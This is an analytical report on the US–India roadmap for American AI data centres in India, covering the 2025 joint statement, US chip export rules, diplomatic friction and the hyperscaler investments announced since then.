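# The US–India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure

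## What Trump and Modi promised in February 2025

The U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure is a plan that President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised on 13 February 2025, when Modi visited the White House. The two governments were to draw it up with private companies by the end of that year. It was supposed to identify obstacles to large American AI data centres in India and set out steps to address them. The promise takes up one long sentence, plus another on related cooperation, in a joint statement of about 3,000 words that is mostly about weapons, trade, energy and migration.

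AI infrastructure means data centres, the chips inside them, and the power and network links they need. Data centres supply compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Most compute comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission of the US Congress, explains that GPUs suit the huge volumes of data in AI work because they do many calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does them more or less in sequence. A roadmap for big American data centres would mostly concern hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run cloud data centres on a very large scale.

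Trump and Modi did not define "AI infrastructure". The US government's definition at the time, in a January 2025 executive order in the Federal Register, covered AI data centres, the generation and storage that power them, and transmission lines. That definition applied only to the order, which Trump revoked in July (Federal Register, 2025), so it is at best a clue to what American officials had in mind.

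### From iCET to TRUST

The two countries already had a technology programme. President Joe Biden and Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, led its first meeting in Washington in January 2023. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) lists the participants, who included the head of NASA and India's telecoms secretary. The meeting was meant to bring together the agencies that fund technology and those that restrict it, and the two sides promised a standing mechanism to address regulatory barriers.

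iCET made slow progress on computing. At that first meeting, the Biden administration pledged to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computing technology to India. Almost a year and a half later, the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024) reported that the administration was still working with Congress to lower them. In January 2025, at Sullivan's last meeting with Doval, the White House listed a framework for mutual investment in AI and for protecting the technology among iCET's achievements, though the two governments were still developing the framework. That month the administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of AI chips to most countries, including India.

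*100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, rates iCET's record as mixed, better on semiconductors, defence, space and export-control talks than on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

The two governments had produced roadmaps before. They promised one on defence industry in January 2023, and by June 2024 the White House was citing projects from it. They had also just finished one on Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from different makers' compatible parts. Biden and Modi released another, on clean-energy supply chains, at their last meeting, with a plan to unlock $1 billion in multilateral finance, according to The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* (2025). Asking officials for a joint document within ten and a half months was ambitious but not unusual.

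The February 2025 statement did not mention iCET. It introduced TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology", in its place. The Wire found the two initiatives' aims strikingly similar. The American list of iCET projects from June 2024 already included critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space. *US - India TRUST Initiative*, from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, therefore oversells the change when it presents TRUST as an upgrade of iCET that reaches into new fields such as these. The clearest novelty was the AI roadmap. Officials on both sides told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the passage on AI was among the simpler ones to negotiate.

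The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the two national security advisers steer TRUST jointly, as they did iCET, but the leaders' statement did not say who would run it. In the spring of 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues found no public sign that the old arrangement would survive. They had heard talk of handing TRUST to deputies and thought this would be a mistake, because the advisers' involvement showed fragmented bureaucracies that the leaders themselves backed the work. By September, the State Department and the National Security Council had both eliminated their offices for technology partnerships, and *How to Rebuild the U.S.-India Relationship Through TRUST* (Kaushik and Ford, 2025) proposed moving the American lead to the Commerce Department.

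The national security advisers seem to have kept responsibility for TRUST. Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, discussed it with Doval in New Delhi in May 2026. The Statesman's *India-US trade deal 99% finalised, says Sergio Gor* (2026) quotes India's foreign ministry calling the pair "the two NSAs".

### The promise, clause by clause

PMIndia (2025), the Indian prime minister's website, has the full text of the joint statement. The American archival record, the White House's *Joint Statement by President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India* (2025), has a note that no original was available for checking. There is little reason to doubt the wording, though, because the Indian copy matches a passage on space that the US government quoted the same day in the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S.-India Joint Statement Highlights Space Cooperation*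 (2025).

Trump and Modi called the roadmap "a central pillar" of TRUST and committed "to work with U.S. and Indian private industry" to "put forward" the document. Companies therefore had a part in the drafting, which makes sense because they would be spending the money and knew what obstacles they faced. "Put forward" is weaker than "sign" or "adopt", and the leaders did not specify who would receive the roadmap.

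The deadline for the roadmap was "by the end of the year". A month later, *US-India Partnership in Technology and Defence* (2025), an answer to parliament from India's Ministry of External Affairs, gave it as "the end of 2025". Chaudhuri and colleagues counted five demands for delivery "this year" in the rest of the statement. They also reported that work on the roadmap had begun by April, and that people expected a clear text by the time Trump came to India for a summit of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) in the last quarter of 2025.

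Next comes the content. The roadmap was to identify constraints to "financing, building, powering, and connecting" the infrastructure. The leaders did not elaborate, but the plain meanings are clear enough:

- Financing is raising the capital for the buildings and for the chips, which are expensive.
- Building takes in land, permits and construction.
- Powering means a large electricity supply that does not cut out.
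- Connecting means the fibre and undersea cables that carry data in and out.

Most of these conditions are in India, where ministries, state governments and utilities have more power to change them than anyone in Washington does.

The roadmap would cover "large-scale U.S.-origin AI infrastructure in India". Neither "large-scale" nor "U.S.-origin" is defined, and there is no minimum size in megawatts or GPUs. "U.S.-origin" could describe a data centre owned by an American company or an Indian-owned one full of American chips, which would be quite different promises. It can hardly refer to where the chips are made, since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them for Nvidia and AMD, as the USCC glossary notes.

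Finally, the roadmap was to come "with milestones and future actions". The governments were therefore to identify the obstacles and also commit to steps that others could check.

The next sentence sets no deadline and requires no document. In it, the two countries promise to "work together to enable" investment in new data centres, cooperation on developing and getting access to "compute and processors for AI", new AI models, and applications for "solving societal challenges". They would do this while addressing the "protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies" and reducing regulatory barriers.

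The main tension in the promise was over chips. India needed access to advanced American processors, and the US government decides which countries may buy them and how many. Washington wanted to keep those controls, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the protection of sensitive technology as key for US officials. Putting both aims in one sentence let each government point to its own half, but left open what would happen when they conflicted.

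Later summaries tend to add to what the joint statement said about the roadmap. Both Chaudhuri and colleagues and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser list "market access" among the roadmap's aims, but that phrase appears in the joint statement's section on trade.

### What each side stood to gain, and what was missing

The roadmap appealed to India as a way to build capacity at home. In *India–US TRUST Initiative (2025)*, the Indian think tank IMPRI expects it to strengthen domestic computing and support the country's AI industry, while giving American companies access to a large market and many engineers. In *Sustaining Momentum in U.S.-India Technology Ties*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States benefits strategically because India offers trusted capacity away from East Asia's chokepoints and data centres in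 India reduce reliance on computing in authoritarian states.

It is unclear how much that strategic case influenced the Trump administration. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that US officials made a point of describing TRUST as purely bilateral and leaving China out of it. If they meant it, the American interest was mainly commercial, and "U.S.-origin" may be the most important word in the promise, because it meant that American firms would sell the machines India hosted.

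Trump and Modi did not name a ministry or agency to write the roadmap, and they committed no public money to it. iCET did have small budgets. In 2024, for example, the two governments planned more than $90 million over five years for a joint research institute, according to the White House. Trump and Modi also set no target for data centres, chips or investment, although in the same statement they aimed for $500 billion in annual trade by 2030.

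The promise also had no legal force, because a joint statement of this kind is a political commitment that requires no ratification and carries no penalty for failure. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the commitments as to-do items that officials would have to justify to each other at regular intervals. That sort of peer pressure can work well enough while both sides are talking and someone is responsible for tracking the commitments.

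### Other promises the roadmap leaned on

Four other commitments in the statement affect how much a roadmap could have achieved. The leaders resolved that their governments would "redouble efforts" to address export controls and reduce barriers to technology transfer, again "while addressing technology security". This is as vague as the line about processors, which covers the same ground.

Trump and Modi committed to building large and small modular American-designed nuclear reactors in India. India had announced that it would take up amendments to its Atomic Energy Act, which governs whether private companies can take part, and its nuclear liability law, which governs who pays after an accident. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that the White House was treating the liability law as a litmus test for the wider agenda. The leaders did not connect the nuclear plans to data centres, though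 a country that wants far more computing needs far more electricity.

Trump and Modi welcomed Meta's plan for an undersea cable of more than 50,000 km connecting five continents, with work to begin in 2025. India said it would invest in maintaining, repairing and financing cables in the Indian Ocean. Of the four commitments, the one on network links depended least on the two governments because Meta had already decided to pay for the cable.

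Trump and Modi planned to negotiate the first tranche of a bilateral trade agreement by the autumn of 2025, and Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that the whole statement depended largely on it. The two governments missed that deadline. In May 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, called the deal 99 per cent finalised, according to a headline in The Statesman. Lalwani (2026) wrote in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* that the talks had reached a plateau by October, and in November the two sides were still negotiating the first tranche, according to Hindustan Times' *US officials visit India to hold talks on proposed BTA* (2026).

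### Four tests of delivery

The wording is loose in places but specific enough to check. The tests below measure whether the two governments did what their leaders committed them to do. They don't count data centres, because American companies could invest heavily in India without any roadmap, and an excellent roadmap could go unused.

1. Did they publish a joint document? Strictly, the leaders promised only to "put forward" a roadmap. But a plan meant to draw in private investment is not much use if investors cannot read it. A company's announcement does not count, and neither does one government's own policy paper. A joint text under another title might, which is why the AI Opportunity Partnership, a statement the two governments signed in February 2026, deserves a look.
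2. Did it come on time? The last possible day was 31 December 2025.
3. Did it name the constraints? It would have to deal with financing, building, powering and connecting, in enough detail for a reader to tell which rule or shortage was to blame. Another general pledge to reduce barriers would only repeat what Trump and Modi had already said.
4. Did it set milestones? These are steps that an outsider could later mark as done or not done, preferably with dates. On its undated page about TRUST, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser writes that milestones "were expected by end 2025", and lists none.

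## Obstacles, chip export rules and diplomatic friction in 2025

On 10 April 2025, eight weeks after Trump and Modi promised the roadmap, Carnegie India held a meeting on what should go into it. The meeting took place during a technology summit that the think tank hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Officials from both countries attended, along with company representatives, lawyers, civil society groups and other experts. Diplomats call this mix of officials and outsiders "Track 1.5". Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) published the takeaways twelve days later in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*. They don't name the participants or say which ideas the officials supported, so their list doesn't show what either government had accepted.

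### What the meeting wanted fixed

Electricity was a large part of the discussion. American companies wanted cheap, reliable and renewable power for their data centres but found poor distribution, too little variety in supply and caps on how much green energy they could use. Some participants suggested small modular reactors, but these are expensive and take six to seven years to build, so Chaudhuri and Mohanty ruled them out for the near term. The more practical ideas included special zones with stable transmission, links between American gas suppliers and Indian customers, and incentives for the state-owned manufacturer Bharat Heavy Electricals to build transformers, which were in short supply.

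Companies also complained about taxes, slow approvals and telecom licensing rules. India's cybersecurity rules could require them to report the same incident several times. The main proposed remedy was single-window clearance, which would let a developer deal with one office for both a data centre and its energy supply.

Participants wanted India to simplify the financial requirements for setting up data centres and to get its public banks to lend for high-end GPUs. They also wanted money from two American agencies, the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. A joint US–India venture capital network would provide further funding.

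Industry representatives objected to the Indian government's draft data protection rules, which included data localisation (requirements to keep certain data inside the country). They wanted the government to open up more of its own datasets instead. Participants also asked for a joint statement supporting open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and felt strongly that Washington should keep its existing exemption of these models from export controls.

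An outsider could check whether India had set up the proposed single-window clearance, but it is hard to say what would count as success for "new diplomatic channels for regulatory reform". None of the recommendations came with a date, and the two governments would still have had to turn them into milestones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first obstacle was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published in the last week of the Biden administration. According to Chaudhuri and Mohanty, the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American data centres there. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Indians joked about the rule giving their country low priority when iCET had been meant to give it privileged access.

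BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies in eighteen favoured places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally keep buying them without a licence. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict controls. India was in the large group between these two, usually called tier two.

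BIS worried about this middle group because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and because a big enough cluster of chips anywhere could train a frontier model. The Biden administration still wanted to sell chips to the group. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

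BIS measured the limits in total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, manages about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap for a tier-two country was 790 million TPP, which gives the figure that people usually quote:

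790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

That limit was the total for the period to the end of 2027. Companies that passed a security review could get "validated end user" status from BIS and had separate limits instead.

| Owner of the chips | Limit in India |
|---|---|
| Any company without validated status | A share of the country cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s |
| An American company with universal validated status | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power |
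| An Indian company with national validated status | Its own allowance, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000) |

Companies with universal status could place a total of no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured countries, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS explained in the questions and answers on its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips sent to validated companies did not count towards the country cap. Very small buyers could each import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

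People at the Carnegie meeting seem to have confused these limits. An executive from an American chip company said India would soon exceed the 50,000-GPU cap, partly because of the 7% limit on what hyperscalers could put in one country. But a validated hyperscaler's chips would not have counted toward the cap. The executive's other reason was better. BIS had set the cap in units of performance, so it would cover fewer chips as chips improved. The executive estimated that it would cover roughly 17,000 chips of the next generation.

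The 50,000 chips that unvalidated buyers across India would have had to share over three years would use only a fraction of the power of one large data center site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need about 35 megawatts. Even if servers, networking and cooling tripled that, the total would be 105 megawatts, around a tenth of what Google's planned site in Visakhapatnam would use. By the end of 2025, that site was planned at about one gigawatt.

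Google could have applied for universal status, which would have exempted it from the country cap but subjected it to the 7% limit. If power use roughly tracks computing performance, a company would need about 14 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide to keep a one-gigawatt project within that limit. The 7% limit could therefore have held up the biggest American projects as well.

Indian companies' access to chips depended on whether they could pass the security review for validation. A validated company could eventually have owned several times as many chips as the country cap allowed all unvalidated buyers combined. C. Raja Mohan, in *India and the United States*, an analysis for a Singapore research institute, writes that tier-two status obstructed India's ability to train large models. That is a fair description of the rule's effect on companies without validation, but it is too strong for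 the rule as a whole.

BIS also allowed for an agreement between governments that could double India's cap if India gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The roadmap would have been an obvious place to record such an agreement, since the leaders had already promised to pair access to processors with controls on them.

### The rules after May 2025

The limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said that it would repeal the rule and had told officials not to enforce it in the meantime (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

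Less than five weeks after the Carnegie meeting, India got more than the participants had asked for, which was a simpler rule that kept its security aims. But the decision applied worldwide, and the announcement mentions neither India nor TRUST, so the roadmap probably deserves little credit. The decision also changed what remained to negotiate, because with the caps gone, most of the obstacles left on the Carnegie list were on the Indian side.

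The announcement left companies uncertain because BIS promised a replacement without describing it, which made it harder to plan data centres that would need new chips for years. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that an older control still applied. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country had needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, wherever they operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to the Diffusion Rule, which had moved this control into a section that BIS then said it would not enforce.

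That control covered buying chips, but it did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips that somebody else had installed in India. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published on 27 October 2026, argued that India was building more compute than it could use at home, and that Chinese developers short of compute would be keen to rent the spare capacity for as long as the gap lasted. This is a prediction about incentives, but a sensible one, since the Chinese developers need chips and the Indian data centres need customers.

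Some people in Washington had reasons to leave the gap open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), Carnegie India's parent organisation, suggests that renting compute to Chinese companies lets the US government see what they are doing, keeps market share for American cloud firms and preserves leverage for later. RASA, a bill in Congress, would instead count remote access to compute as an export, which would let BIS regulate it. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department loosened its policy on direct sales in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and began to review applications case by case, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

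In November 2026 the administration issued a rule to close the gap without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) said the rule, which took effect on 19 November, would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule, three parts of which matter for India.

- It repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licensing system, and goes back to requiring licences for the groups of countries that BIS calls D:1, D:4 and D:5. India is in none of them. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted, and India is not on that list either. An ordinary sale to an Indian or American company in India should therefore need no licence on account of the destination, which is better treatment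 than Singapore gets.
- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, and BIS adds together sites that are networked to work as one.
- The same test applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

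The United States also still claims the right to control advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's GPUs, which are made in Taiwan.

This closes most of the gap that Rhodium described three weeks earlier. Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of computing capacity, but an Indian operator with empty racks now needs a licence from BIS to take on a large Chinese customer. Enforcement will depend on what exporters and data-centre operators know about their customers' parent companies. Legal disputes may also follow, since Morrison Foerster calls some of the administration's assertions about existing arrangements "contestable".

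### Talks, tariffs and Pakistan

Chip policy was moving in India's favour by the middle of 2025, but the wider relationship was getting worse.

The first setback was that the US national security adviser's visit to India, planned for April, did not take place. Chaudhuri and colleagues had expected the two governments to launch TRUST formally during the visit, and they urged the two countries' national security advisers to meet soon and start the initiative.

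In late May, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and its deputy national security adviser, Pavan Kapoor, discussed TRUST with American officials in Washington. Vision IAS's *Get AI-Ready Before More TRUST* (2025), a news summary from an exam-coaching company, gives few details. It says the end of the Diffusion Rule was welcome but had limited immediate effect because India still had to build the data centres, and it describes the coming Quad summit as a chance to present findings and reforms. It mentions no agreed text or schedule for the roadmap.

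India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025. Trump announced the ceasefire on 10 May and took credit for it, while India insisted that the two militaries had agreed to it directly. Raja Mohan writes that Trump's involvement revived an Indian suspicion, dating from the 1970s, that Washington favours Pakistan.

In August 2025 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on many Indian goods and then added another 25%, citing India's purchases of Russian oil. The two governments did not agree on a framework to ease the dispute until February 2026.

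These obstacles may well have delayed the roadmap, though this is inferred only from the timing. Insiders had told Chaudhuri and colleagues in the spring that trade and nuclear liability would "ultimately shade all else", and the trade talks then missed their autumn deadline. The Quad summit in India, where the roadmap was expected to be announced, did not take place in 2025 either, which may have made it easier to put off finishing the text.

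Diplomatic friction may not have been the only obstacle to the roadmap. The April visit fell through before the conflict and the August tariffs. Raja Mohan calls 2025 turbulent but thinks technology cooperation continued to advance slowly. The closure of Washington's technology partnership offices could have stalled the work even if relations had been excellent. In July, Trump also ordered federal agencies to promote exports of American AI worldwide, from chips and servers to models, which gave Washington a way to pursue much of what it wanted from the roadmap without negotiating one with India.

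Better evidence would be a negotiator's statement that work stopped because of the tariffs, or a record of one side cancelling a roadmap meeting. Without such evidence, the quarrels seem likely to have contributed, but it is hard to judge how much. They were certainly not fully resolved by the deadline. India was not a member when the United States launched Pax Silica, its coalition on AI and chip supply chains, in December 2025.

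## American data-centre investment in India since 2025

Between October and December 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced plans to spend a combined $67.5 billion in India, even though Trump's tariffs on many Indian goods stood at 50%. Meta announced its own plans in June 2026, and Amazon added another $13 billion that month. Much of this money is for things other than data centres, and by December 2026 only a small part of the new data-centre capacity was running.

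### The four companies' plans

| Company | Announced | Sum and period | Place, capacity and partners | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | About $15 billion, 2026–2030 | Visakhapatnam; one gigawatt at first; AdaniConneX and Airtel | Under construction, first phase due in 2028 |
| Microsoft | January 2025 | $3 billion, to the end of 2026 | Several cities; no capacity given | Nearly at the end of its period |
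| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029 | Hyderabad and three older regions; no capacity given | New Hyderabad region running since August 2026, expansion continuing |
| Amazon | December 2025 and June 2026 | $48 billion, 2026–2030, of which over $21 billion is for AI and cloud | Mumbai and Hyderabad; no capacity given | Existing sites running, expansion announced |
| Meta | June 2026 | No sum given | Jamnagar; 168 megawatts; Reliance | Announced, due by mid-2028 |

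Google is planning the biggest single project. *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* describes a data-centre campus, new energy sources, more fibre and a landing point for several undersea cables, all in or around the port city of Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said the campus would start at one gigawatt and grow to "multiple gigawatts", according to the German broadcaster DW. Google broke ground in 2026. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the first phase, on three campuses, should open in 2028. *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026) reports that Andhra Pradesh's chief minister has set the opening for that date. It is India's Independence Day, so the date may be more of a political target than an engineer's estimate.

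On 1 December 2026, Google and the state government announced that they would expand the project with a plant in Visakhapatnam to assemble racks of AI hardware, and a logistics hub to store equipment, according to The New Indian Express's *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026).

Microsoft has the clearest case of new capacity that customers can already use. It opened its Hyderabad cloud region on 6 August, with Adani Group and HDFC Bank among the early users (Microsoft, 2026). The region's size is hard to judge because Microsoft compared it to roughly two Eden Gardens cricket stadiums and did not give a figure in megawatts. Microsoft's $17.5 billion investment in India also pays for training programmes and the running costs of a business with more than 22,000 employees there, and the company did not say how much is for data centres.

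Amazon (2025) committed more than $35 billion "across all its businesses", which include warehouses and deliveries. In June 2026 it added $13 billion for AI and cloud and put its total for these at over $21 billion. So about $8 billion of the original $35 billion, less than a quarter, was for AI and cloud. People often misread the full $35 billion as spending on AI infrastructure, as Jaishankar and Bean do in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, an analysis from the think tank ORF America.

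The same mistake probably explains a widely reported total. ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) cites the brokerage ICICI Securities for $80.5 billion of AI and data-centre commitments by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That is the sum of Google's $15 billion, Microsoft's $17.5 billion and Amazon's full $48 billion. If only the AI and cloud part of Amazon's commitment is counted, the total falls to about $53.5 billion, which still includes Microsoft's spending on training and salaries.

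Meta will lease a 168-megawatt data centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat, from Reliance, India's largest private company, with an option to expand (Meta, 2026). Jaishankar and Bean give the capacity as 186 megawatts, but both companies say 168. Reliance will design, build and run the centre, and promises to deliver it within two years (Reliance Industries, *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat*, 2026).

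These are large projects by Indian standards. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put India's operating data-centre capacity at 2.2 gigawatts in 2025, including 275 megawatts dedicated to AI, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually* (2026). Google's first gigawatt would be more than three times that AI capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects India's total capacity to reach 12 gigawatts by 2030. Rhodium Group expects capacity to at least triple in three years and counts more than $300 billion in investment commitments over the year to October 2026.

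Totals like that deserve some caution, because announced investments may not happen. In February, Fortune (2026) reported $200 billion in potential investment that the Indian government "hopes would flow in". Andhra Pradesh's chief minister claims the state alone has received proposals worth 32.49 lakh crore rupees (roughly $340 billion) since June 2024, but that figure covers all industries. A lot of the money is also Indian. Reliance alone plans to spend $110 billion on AI infrastructure over seven years, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Platforms partners Reliance Industries to build its first AI-ready data centre*.

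### What $15 billion buys

Google's plan is the only one of the four with both a sum and a capacity, so it is the only one that allows a rough check:

$15 billion ÷ 1 gigawatt = $15 per watt

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion to $60 billion, including around $35 billion for Nvidia's products. By those figures, Google's sum is 25% to 30% of the cost of a full gigawatt, enough to pay for 250 to 300 megawatts with everything installed. Alternatively, at the low end of Huang's range, it would cover the buildings, power and cooling for the whole gigawatt, but none of Nvidia's products.

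Google's money could go further than this for several reasons. Google designs its own AI chips, which probably cost it less than Nvidia's. Construction is also cheap in India, and Rhodium Group ranks Mumbai as the world's second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. Some of the machines will run Search, Maps and YouTube, and not all of these need to be top-end AI hardware. Adani and Airtel may also be paying for some of the infrastructure themselves.

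Google's $15 billion must also pay for undersea cable landings, fibre and energy projects, so it seems very unlikely to be enough to fill a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with leading AI chips by 2030. Google has probably committed to the site and a first batch of computing, and will decide later how quickly to fill the rest. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so even a full campus would need further spending.

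### Who pays

Google, Microsoft and Amazon present these sums as their own investments and don't explain how they will raise the money. Indian partners pay some of the cost. AdaniConneX, a joint venture of the Adani group, is developing the Visakhapatnam campus and green energy infrastructure with Google, according to W.Media's *Adani and Google partner to build India's largest data center campus* (2025). Reliance builds the Jamnagar site and rents it to Meta, which also pays for all of the site's energy and water. Meta has separately contracted 925 megawatts of new solar and wind power from two Indian suppliers.

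None of the four companies mentions an American public lender in its announcements. This is only weak evidence that no such lender took part, since companies rarely list their creditors in press releases. Participants in the Carnegie India meeting had wanted money from the US Development Finance Corporation, but the companies that made the largest commitments are among those that need it least, so it would not be surprising if no public lender was involved.

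India's main contribution is a tax holiday, which the government proposed in its budget on 1 February 2026. The exemption runs from tax year 2026–27 to 2046–47, according to a government statement in IANS's *Budget 2026–27 fuels India's rise as a global hub*. That is 21 tax years, though some sources say 20. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* says the changes were to take effect on 1 April 2026 and the holiday ends on 31 March 2047. Rhodium Group, which calls it a 20-year holiday, already counts it among the causes of the boom.

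The tax holiday is for foreign companies that sell cloud services from data centres in India, and its terms depend on where the customer is. If an American company uses servers in Hyderabad to serve a bank in Germany, India will not tax the company's income from that sale, provided that it buys its data-centre services from an Indian operator on the government's approved list. If the customer is a hospital in Delhi, the company has to sell through an Indian reseller, and the ordinary tax rules apply.

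The Indian operator still pays tax on its own profit. It will often belong to the same group as the foreign company, and tax officials may then dispute what one charges the other. The budget therefore offers a "safe harbour". Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) describes this as a preset profit margin that tax officials generally accept without a detailed audit. Vikaspedia, a government information site, gives the margin as 15%. An operator with costs of $100 million could declare a profit of $15 million, pay tax on that and avoid the dispute.

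State governments also offer concessions on land, power and duties. According to IndBiz's *Google, Adani and Airtel join forces*, Andhra Pradesh wants 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2029. That is almost three times India's total in 2025. Rhodium Group thinks these state deals are the least secure part of the package. States justified them with promises of jobs, but data centres employ few people once built. If voters notice, a state with strained finances has good reason to revise the terms, while the federal tax holiday looks safer.

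### The obstacles in 2026

Financing, one of the four constraints the roadmap was supposed to address, no longer looks like much of a problem for the largest American companies. Building, powering and connecting data centres are still difficult.

A typical data-centre project can need 30 to 40 separate approvals, according to Rhodium Group, which also calls land acquisition a serious challenge across the country. The Carnegie participants had asked for a single government office to handle approvals. Reliance now advertises itself as a "single-window solutions provider" for hyperscalers, which probably helps explain why Google and Meta chose big Indian partners. A conglomerate that already has land, power and experience with officials can make it much easier for a foreign company to build, though it presumably charges for this.

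Jaishankar and Bean report that import licences and certifications for hardware can take four or five months, because companies need authorisations from several Indian agencies. These delays are a problem for operators, who regularly replace their processors. Import duties, and uncertainty about them, also affect server racks and repaired chips. Google's assembly plant could ease some of these problems, but it will still need imported parts.

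Undersea cables take longer because more agencies have to approve the equipment. Jaishankar and Bean put the wait at up to eight months, on top of initial project approvals that can take years. Both Google and Meta are counting on new cables.

Electricity is one of the obstacles, even though India wastes a large amount of solar power. In the second quarter of 2026, the country discarded more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar output, 11% of the total, because the grid could not carry it, according to Rhodium Group. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts over the quarter, enough in theory for three or four sites like Google's. But data centres also need power at night, when solar panels produce none, so India needs storage and other sources of electricity as well as transmission lines.

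Wholesale electricity prices fell by 16% in 2025, but industrial customers' bills can remain high because they include surcharges that subsidise other users, as well as high duties and transmission charges. Google has committed to paying for its own dedicated transmission and will fund battery storage with a local utility. These measures help Google, but few smaller companies could afford them.

Local opposition is a newer problem. Residents of Visakhapatnam have resisted Google's project because they fear it will harm the environment, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). ICICI Securities expects water consumption by data centres in India to more than double by 2030. Google has begun a watershed plan and promised clean drinking water systems near its campuses, and Meta's site will use desalinated seawater for cooling.

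Jaishankar and Bean want the two governments to revive a high-technology dialogue where the relevant agencies could settle questions about digital trade, export controls and cybersecurity reporting. Apparently no existing channel was doing this well enough by mid-2026, more than a year after Trump and Modi promised to work on many of the same problems.

### Who will use the computing

Rhodium Group argues that Indian demand is weak, noting that much of the country's existing compute sits idle even at subsidised rates. If so, the new data centres would mostly serve customers abroad while Indian communities supply the land, water and power.

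Microsoft and Google dispute doubts about demand. In an interview in Republic World's *Microsoft Says Its Biggest Data Centre in India Will Be Operational*, Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for India and South Asia, spoke of "massive demand" for the company's Azure cloud service and AI assistant. Microsoft also reports "strong double-digit growth" on Azure in India over the past two years. Alexander Smith, an infrastructure executive at Google, told Dhruvaraj that consumers, businesses and government were all adopting AI. Smith cited an eye hospital that uses AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, a condition that can cause blindness. Smith said the tool already works but needs more local infrastructure to spread to hundreds of hospitals.

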